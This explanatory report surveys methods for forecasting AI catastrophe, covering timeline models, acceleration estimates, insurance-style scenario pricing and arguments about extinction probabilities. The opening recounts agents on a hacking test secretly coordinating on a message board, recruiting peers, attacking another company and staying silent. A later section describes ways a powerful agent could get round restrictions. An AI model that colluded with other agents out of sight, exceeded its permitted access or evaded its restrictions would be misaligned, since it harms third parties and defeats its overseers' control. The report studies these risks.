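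According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the software teams, although the agents may have had other reasons to stay silent.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. These conditions were related, because agents that could not succeed alone had the most reason to look for help. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and only one had to start a message board for all the others to be able to find it.

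No test of a single agent could have forecast the incident by itself, because an agent working alone has no peers to join. Earlier tests had measured hacking ability and cheating, which were both necessary for the incident. Even Cotra began the investigation expecting that a few agents had broken out separately or that one had created several helpers.

The more useful warnings came from watching many agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board. A later review found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the incident. These signs could have justified testing what connected agents would do, though they wouldn't have given the probability of an attack on another company.

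The rate also depended on the safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A test without those safeguards can therefore greatly overstate the risk from ordinary use, just as a test without other agents can understate it.

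Researchers could test for group effects by showing an agent a message board filled with simulated peers and measuring how often it joins them. They would also need to know how often real agents create such boards and how many others each one recruits. If each misbehaving agent, including each recruit, recruits an average of 0.5 others, one initial case leads to two in total. If the average is 0.9, one case leads to ten, and if it is more than one, the behaviour can spread until there are few agents left to recruit. Raising the average from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the total, as would doubling the number of agents that misbehave without encouragement.

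## The AI Futures Model and other scenario methods

When AI systems help to build better AI systems, each improvement could shorten or lengthen the wait for the next one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an attempt to calculate which will happen. It is a *scenario model*, a described or simulated course of events that follows from stated assumptions. Its main results are dates at which AI might reach certain abilities.

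Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024 (*Introducing AI 2027*). The group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The group published a simpler forecasting model with the story, which the December 2025 model has since replaced as its forecasting model.

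### Coding, research taste and acceleration

The AI Futures Model divides progress into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company.
2. AI acquires *research taste*, the judgement needed to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researchers and makes all of them unnecessary.
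3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power.

Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster. Its benefits shrink once the company has more experiments ready than computers to run them on. After that, most further gains must come from better research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable.

*Effective compute* links the stages. It is the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains its next system with ten times as much computing and software that is five times as efficient, effective compute rises 50-fold. In the model, more effective compute improves coding and taste, which speed up research. Faster research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again.

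Whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes a compact equation for the second effect:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is the amount of research done per year, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder. Suppose computing power stays fixed and R grows in proportion to S^m, where m measures how strongly better software increases the research AI does. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, growth speeds up by itself. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before.

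With β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, invented values of m give these results:

| m | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 |

In the first row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so a model needs an upper limit on efficiency, and the AI Futures Model has one.

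On its median settings, the model does not predict that improvements in AI's research taste alone would produce self-sustaining acceleration. Each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last. But the settings are uncertain, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Even when the doublings get longer, progress can be fast because companies keep adding computers. The simulations therefore range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until companies add more computing power.

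Nobody has measured m the way chemists measured rate constants. The AI Futures Project estimated the pace of improvement in taste from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. It acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considers the model the best one of AI automating its own development, but he trusts its predictions of when automation will arrive more than its predictions of what happens afterward.

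### One parameter and a 21-year difference

The December 2025 version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady pace. But if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling, so the AI Futures Project preferred a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

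The forecast depends heavily on how much faster each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this one parameter can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling delayed it by five years, to 2034. Past data can't show which curve is right, because several fit about equally well and diverge only later. It is also unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

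METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks *f*, the share of AI research work that AI can do. In the model, human researchers concentrate on the remaining work, so their output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when half the work is automated and 100 when 99% is. The share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never quite reaches 100%.

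For example, suppose AI can do half the work, and raising that share to 73% takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute, which is within METR's range. On the same curve, going from half to 99% takes about a million-fold increase. METR assumed that in January 2026 computing was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes a little over five years. Automation would shorten this, and the slower growth in computing that METR expects after 2029 would lengthen it.

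METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and to how readily extra capability turns into automated work, and most of the other parameters hardly affect it. This suggests that the main conclusion of the AI Futures Model doesn't depend on its most disputed curve. But METR's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and many of its values came from other forecasts and from asking around, so it doesn't independently confirm that conclusion. The whole exercise took about 15 hours. METR also couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

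The simpler model omits research taste, so it doesn't cover what follows automation. Its prediction of very powerful AI by the mid-2030s rests only on continued growth and partial automation, so a sceptic has to dispute those trends rather than the idea of runaway self-improvement.

### The dispute over the first timelines model

In 2025, a computational physicist examined the code of the earlier model published with *AI 2027* and found that its accelerating curve reached infinity on a fixed date regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time. The doublings lasted 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 45 months.

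A reader tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for superhuman coding was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also objected that the 10% was fixed, with no uncertainty range and little justification. A forecast made with such a curve depends mostly on that choice, so a Monte Carlo simulation that varies everything else misrepresents the uncertainty.

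Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, read the critique before publication and accepted some of it. The authors let the 10% vary in a revised version, and Lifland agreed to withdraw an argument about shrinking delays before release, which in fact pointed towards slower growth. They did not accept that the method was unsound, and one of them replied in the later discussion that forecasts with intuitive estimates are common and often useful, for instance in intelligence analysis.

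*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* calls the objections excellent but objects that they require a forecast to meet the standards of a physics model before anyone may use it for decisions. This is a fair point about decisions, since people who reject the model still have to plan for some date, but it doesn't justify the shape of the model's curve. Ozone modellers had to guess future emissions but not the chemistry, whereas the disputed guess in the timelines model was about the rule that governs how the system changes.

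The authors later found faults of their own. The first model had ignored the growing difficulty of software research, so that an AI which doubled the research effort doubled the speed of progress for ever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models on Lifland's median settings. The date of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

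| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mainly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing for experiments included as a limit | About 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 of those five years came from new measurements, which showed the horizon growing more slowly than expected. The rest came from rebuilding the model and choosing new inputs. The ozone forecasts also changed widely, but Johnston and colleagues could attribute most of the changes to particular reactions that chemists had remeasured.

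### From AI 2027 to the November 2026 update

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail, which here allows for the possibility that AI takes decades.

In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the new model's output using their own judgement. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo thought the model's dates were too late but kept its median and widened the range on both sides. By the following spring, new evidence had persuaded them that progress would be faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar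 amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to the time horizon to the model: company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

A simplified version shows how the method works. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, a gain of 1 over normal speed. An automated coder would need to raise it to about 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until May 2028.

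The present value of uplift is uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to about September 2027. This 20-month range is much smaller than 21 years, and better studies could narrow it.

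The same update made the model account for the time needed to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from better software. This reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists changes in judgement separately. Halstead, for instance, cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and Kokotajlo moved the model's date forward by a month. Their final forecasts for the automated coder differed mainly at the late end:

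| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed what they already believed.

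Less than three months later, the model failed a test. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with the most aggressive author's settings, the August model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance.

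The authors responded by changing their forecasts before they knew how to change the model. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all mental work will arrive before 2028. Before these changes, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

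Two methods supported the new dates. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A rerun of the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, gave a median of February 2027.

Ozone researchers had filtered their simulations in the same way, but here the measurement was at the far edge of the model's predictions, so only runs with unusual settings passed. If the model was wrong because it lacked some process, the filter would have picked runs that matched the acceleration for the wrong reason, and their predictions for later years would be unreliable. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure and reached no firm conclusion. Much of the evidence also comes from one company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker than it looks.

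The model's failed prediction counts in its favour in one respect, because people could check it within months and see in which direction it was wrong. Most of the estimates of AI catastrophe discussed so far have never been tested this way. The physicist's criticisms of the first model remain correct, but that model's dates are now closer to its authors' expectations than the repaired version's dates are.

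### How far the acceleration evidence reaches

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding concerns only AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need to collect data about other kinds of work, before it surpasses experts in every field. The AI Futures Model treats this transition as one more research milestone, but METR's report gives no new reason to accept that step to someone who already doubted it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing for experiments caused part of the acceleration, in which case AI itself contributed less.

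In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts the case for earlier automation but draws a weaker conclusion about what comes next, and still thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. He splits the feedback loop into three links, and its strength depends on all three together. The first link is from better AI to more research labour, and recent experience suggests that it is stronger than he had thought. The second is from more labour to more research overall. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing rules out the most pessimistic views of this link, but a shortage could still appear later. The third link, from research back to better AI, also looks somewhat stronger.

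The speed of AI progress after AI research is fully automated matters for a forecast of catastrophe. If progress slowed, people might have years to study very capable systems before superintelligent ones appeared. The superhuman AI researcher could arrive on the same date whether or not progress slowed afterward.

### The effect of a six-week training delay

Researchers can also use the AI Futures Model to compare policies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next AI system by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the model to estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

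The figure is small because research continues during the delay. A company that starts training a system six weeks late can use what it has learned in those six weeks, so the system begins with better software and makes up most of the lost time.

Making a company wait before it uses a new system for research has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland calculates that if it kept this up throughout the acceleration, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second is delayed more because every new generation of AI has to wait.

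Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same model to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best system already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

Comparisons of this kind can be more reliable than the dates themselves, because an error cancels out if it affects the runs with and without a delay equally. An error in the strength of the feedback would not cancel out, because that strength determines how much effect a lost month has. All these estimates come from one model, so their agreement mainly shows that different people used it consistently.

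### Where the calculation stops

The model has no way to convert a two-to-three-day delay in capability into a reduction in risk. That would require knowing how much the chance of catastrophe falls with each extra month of preparation. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, but this is a judgement about how hard the safety problem is, not an output of the model.

The AI Futures Model calculates when AI might reach certain abilities. It doesn't include the aims of AI systems, the quality of companies' monitoring or what an AI would do if it could escape control. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Readers can't change an input in the model to see how that danger varies.

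The story in *AI 2027* has a "race" ending, in which misaligned AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and expert comments, then discarded it and wrote it again. They reached the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. Which branch occurs depends on what people decide, and *AI 2027* gives no calculated probability for either.

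The AI Futures Model's dates could replace the first of Carlsmith's six probabilities, that people will be able to build advanced AI by a given date, but the other five would still be opinions.

Epoch AI's GATE model also covers the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. With its median settings, it predicted AGI in 2034. It doesn't model effects beyond the economy, so it gives no probability of misalignment or catastrophe either.

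Writing a scenario, unlike listing premises, requires putting events in order and asking what each actor would know at the time. For example, a company may discover signs of misalignment when a rival is two months behind, and that timing could decide whether the company stops. Neither Carlsmith's premises nor the LoC score accounts for the rival's position. Writing out the sequence shows which interactions a calculation would need to include.

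A detailed scenario also contains claims that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. In November, the acceleration caused by AI alone was five months ahead of the scenario. The results differ partly because the earlier grades averaged many measures, including computing and revenue. AI's contribution to research had been one of the slower measures.

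The political predictions have been less accurate. *AI 2027* expected the Chinese government to have merged its leading AI projects and given them priority for computing power by the middle of 2026, but its authors saw no sign of this. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, where the technical predictions mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge over a political choice, so the forecasters' good record on technology gives little support to the part of the scenario that determines whether anyone survives.

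### Disaster scenarios priced by underwriters

SaferAI's cyber models also started from scenarios, but mostly from attacks that criminals were already carrying out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. Writers create detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate how often each might occur and how much damage it would do.

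The method has a precedent in US terrorism insurance. A federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The scenario gives the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind, so insurers can look up which of their customers are in the affected area.

In the AI version, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to a group of underwriters, who estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it occurs, taking any real incidents into account. The agency combines their answers, publishes the result and writes the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. Writers who have spent weeks making a disaster believable are probably not the best judges of how likely it is.

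The simplest formula for combining the estimates is the *compound Poisson process*, which insurers use for losses that come from occasional separate events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total damage over t years, N(t) is the number of disasters in that time, and each Z is the damage from one of them. Disasters occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, so the expected number is λt. The expected total damage is λt multiplied by the average damage per disaster.

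Suppose underwriters assess two invented kinds of disaster over ten years:

| | Rate per year | Average damage | Expected damage in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | 0.1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 63% |
| Collapse of a payment network | 0.002 | $50 billion | $1 billion | 2% |

The last column comes from 1 − e^(−λt). Both disasters have the same expected cost, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

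The formula can also estimate the chance of passing a damage threshold, which a forecast of catastrophe needs and SaferAI's annual averages didn't provide. If damage follows an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are increasingly rare, about 37% of the power failures and 98% of the payment collapses would cost more than $1 billion, the threshold in California's law. Multiplying each share by the yearly rate of that event and adding the results gives 0.039 such disasters a year, or a 32% chance of at least one in ten years.

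Its accuracy depends on the rates and the damage estimates. The terrorism exercise provides a precedent only for the damage estimates, because insurers are mainly asked to estimate losses. They can do this fairly well because they know what they have insured in Atlanta, but they can't use that information to estimate how often someone will attack the city. For a new kind of AI disaster, underwriters would have no claims history for the rate and perhaps little for the damage.

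The basic formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that one disaster doesn't affect the next. AI capabilities change within months, and a first disaster could encourage imitators or lead governments to impose controls. Carpenter and colleagues extend the formula to include gradual losses as well as sudden ones, and they add up several categories of risk. A more flexible formula can represent changing rates and links between disasters, but researchers still have to estimate the size of these effects.

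The level of detail is another difficulty. A bomb has practically no chance of going off on one particular corner at eleven o'clock on a particular morning, so the scenario has to stand for a class of similar attacks. The total leaves out most of the danger if the class is too narrow, and counts some of it twice if two classes overlap. Underwriters would have to agree on the boundaries before their rates could be meaningful, and Wisakanto and colleagues would have to do the same before adding up their risk pathways.

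Details in a scenario are more useful for finding ways to prevent a disaster than for estimating its probability. Carpenter and colleagues favour scenarios in which a different action at an earlier step would have stopped the harm. To explain how thousands of isolated agents came to attack another company, a writer would have had to give them some way to communicate, and OpenAI could then have looked for it. A scenario used this way only has to be possible, so the lack of a measured probability matters much less.

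Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the third group into the second. Their main argument for writing scenarios is that an analyst who relies only on past events will treat the worst disaster so far as the worst possible. They also expect scenarios to calm some fears, because a vague catastrophe can look less likely once somebody has to describe each step.

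The size of the third group is unknown. If each round of scenario writing produces a new kind of disaster with large expected harm, the list is far from complete. If new scenarios start to resemble the old ones, the writers may have covered most of the danger, or they may have run out of ideas.

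## Arguments that no informative model can be built yet

Scenario writers can't tell how complete their list of imagined disasters is, but they can keep adding to it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) raises a more basic difficulty. A model simple enough to solve may be too simple to represent the danger. The paper examines what a model would have to include before it could help settle one common argument that AI will cause extinction. It takes no position on whether that conclusion is true.

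### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues consider an extreme form of it, the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law.

They call this the weak version because it concerns only what happens as optimisation increases without limit. A quantitative version would state how much optimisation is dangerous for a particular goal. A companion post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, distinguishes the claim that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation from the claim that a single level is dangerous for all of them. If one goal became dangerous at level 10, the next at 100, the next at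 1,000 and so on without end, the first claim would be true and the second false. Forecasting catastrophe requires knowing the level for the goals and systems that people build, so even a proof of the weak version wouldn't supply a probability.

Nobody should test the hypothesis directly, and less direct experiments may require building the powerful AI that would create the danger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore look for a theoretical test. The argument they want to test has four steps:

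1. People can't specify exactly what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
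4. Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. It could act through people or organisations, build tools or copies of itself, disable the restriction, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

They illustrate the last step with a robot that has been told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could rub out the chalk, upload its code to a nearby computer or persuade someone outside to follow its instructions. It might also discover a way of manipulating people that nobody knew about.

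### What a model would have to contain

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a rocket example. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Even a very precise model can't test Bob's objection if the Moon in it doesn't move. A model that includes the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time might be able to, even if it is inaccurate in other ways. But it could still lack something important, such as the Moon's diameter.

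A model for testing the extinction argument must similarly contain whatever each step relies on. Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions from the four steps and add a fifth that applies to any model:

| Condition | Something that fails it |
|---|---|
| The things people value are not basic building blocks of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual meeting space full of objects that do nothing |
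| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The agent has at least one of the four ways around restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game *Minecraft* |
| The designer tried to represent the real phenomenon | Chess, used as a model of a medieval war |

It is fairly easy to meet one condition at a time. In *Core War*, programs fight for control of a simulated computer and can copy themselves. In the board game *Diplomacy*, skilled human opponents react flexibly to what an agent does. Neither game has an outcome that could reasonably stand for human extinction.

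For a rigorous theoretical answer, the model must also be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal an agent might have and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't, and neither would a simulation of it that ran on Newtonian physics.

The other conditions make a model harder to solve. A room with 10 objects, each of which the agent can break or leave alone, has 1,024 possible states. With 100 objects it has about 10³⁰, and the number grows further if the agent can take the objects apart and build something from the pieces, or if other agents react. Mathematicians can sometimes solve a model with that many states without working through each one, but their methods usually depend on the regularity that these conditions remove.

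None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the conditions is solvable, but they don't prove that every model meeting the conditions must be unsolvable. Which models count as solvable also depends on what experts can do at the time, so better mathematical tools could make more models solvable.

If *Extinction Risks from AI* is right, the lack of a mathematical proof that AI is dangerous is very weak evidence that it is safe. In a post announcing the paper, Kovarik argues that computer scientists would have been unlikely to find evidence of the danger with their usual methods even if it were real. But a simple model in which AI destroys humanity wouldn't be good evidence of danger either, since its designer may have built in the result.

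### Solving a model and running one

The argument concerns only an agent with mistaken goals and unlimited power to pursue them, which is narrower than the phrase "extinction risk from AI" suggests. It therefore isn't an objection to SaferAI's models of criminals who use AI to attack companies. Kovarik and colleagues expect that other kinds of extinction risk would also be hard to model, but they haven't worked out the conditions. A forecast for the next few years also has to describe real systems, which have limits such as those METR found in AI companies' internal agents. The weak version of the hypothesis doesn't describe such systems.

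Kovarik and colleagues also treat solvability differently from the other conditions, because researchers can still experiment with a model that meets all the others but can't be solved. For example, researchers ran the ozone models and checked the results against measurements without an exact solution for the atmosphere. METR similarly learned a lot from the records of the Hugging Face attack without working out the agents' best possible strategy.

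However, experiments solve only part of the problem, because a simulation shows what an agent did, which may be much less than it could have done. An agent trying to get around a restriction will look for what its designers forgot, whereas chlorine atoms react at the same rate whatever a modeller has forgotten. A more capable agent will look more thoroughly. A simulation in which today's agents stay within their restrictions is therefore weak evidence about much stronger agents, and testing the stronger ones could be dangerous.

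The conditions can also be used to check whether a model can test this argument. The simulations by Huang and colleagues can't, because they counted only harmful actions specified in advance, so an agent that found a different way to cause harm would have passed. The AI Futures Model can't either, because it has no outcome that represents harm to people. Both can still be used to answer other questions.

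Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem splits into independent parts, each simple enough to study separately. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) connects several such parts. Errors in training and in specifying goals make a model's learned objective differ from what its developer intended, and strong optimisation then exploits the difference. The paper concludes that this leads to loss of control unless something limits the optimisation. It supports the separate links with formal and experimental results but joins them by argument. It does not give a rate for each link or a measured threshold at which optimisation becomes too strong. Even if each part is manageable, a model still needs a rule for combining them, which is one of the six requirements that the ozone models met.

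### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to putting any number on the danger, at least for use by governments. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that if it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from. They see three possible explanations and argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

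An *inductive* estimate uses records of similar events. Car insurers can choose between several sets of past drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the choice, which is accurate enough to set prices. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

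A *deductive* estimate uses a reliable theory of how the event would happen. Scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid by combining theory with records of past impacts, although no human has seen an impact large enough to cause it. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose impacts of a certain energy occur once a year, and every tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic would then occur about once in 260,000 years. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

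Researchers can use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones because large asteroids obey the same laws as small ones. Extrapolating from minor AI incidents to a catastrophe would be less reliable, because a catastrophe might have a different cause. Companies also change their systems after an incident, so the relationship between size and frequency wouldn't stay fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss attempts to use the amount of computing the brain does to predict when AI will match humans. They consider the assumptions behind these predictions far weaker than those about asteroids. The calculations also don't address loss of control.

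A *subjective* estimate relies on the forecaster's judgement, as Carlsmith's does. Narayanan and Kapoor use results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. They still gave very different probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter of answers at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
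|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Later estimates haven't converged. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists prominent experts whose figures range from 0% to almost 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to a similar question. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates but made them less certain. These models learn from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

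### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it is hard to earn trust in forecasts of rare events through a record of past success. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1%, and so greatly exaggerate rare dangers. Under a common scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

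That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions hide the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration in principle. They would still have to show that skill on those questions carries over to predicting extinction from AI, so the lack of comparable events is a better objection than the number of questions needed.

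Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Scoring can also push estimates down. In March 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions that these forecasters can safely predict survival, because their points won't matter if everyone is dead.

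Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

This is a strong objection, and their later work partly addresses it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that would be helpful, or at least harmless, even if its main assumptions are wrong, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledges that some of its other proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*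 accepts that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but argues that they need stronger justification. How much justification a government needs is a political question, which a better model of AI risk could inform but not settle.

### Forecasts as a tool for policy

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Policymakers can't avoid having some view of the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe policies that would help if it were "negligible". Hickman argues that policymakers can state such views more clearly in numbers than in words, and that numbers make it easier to see what would change those views.

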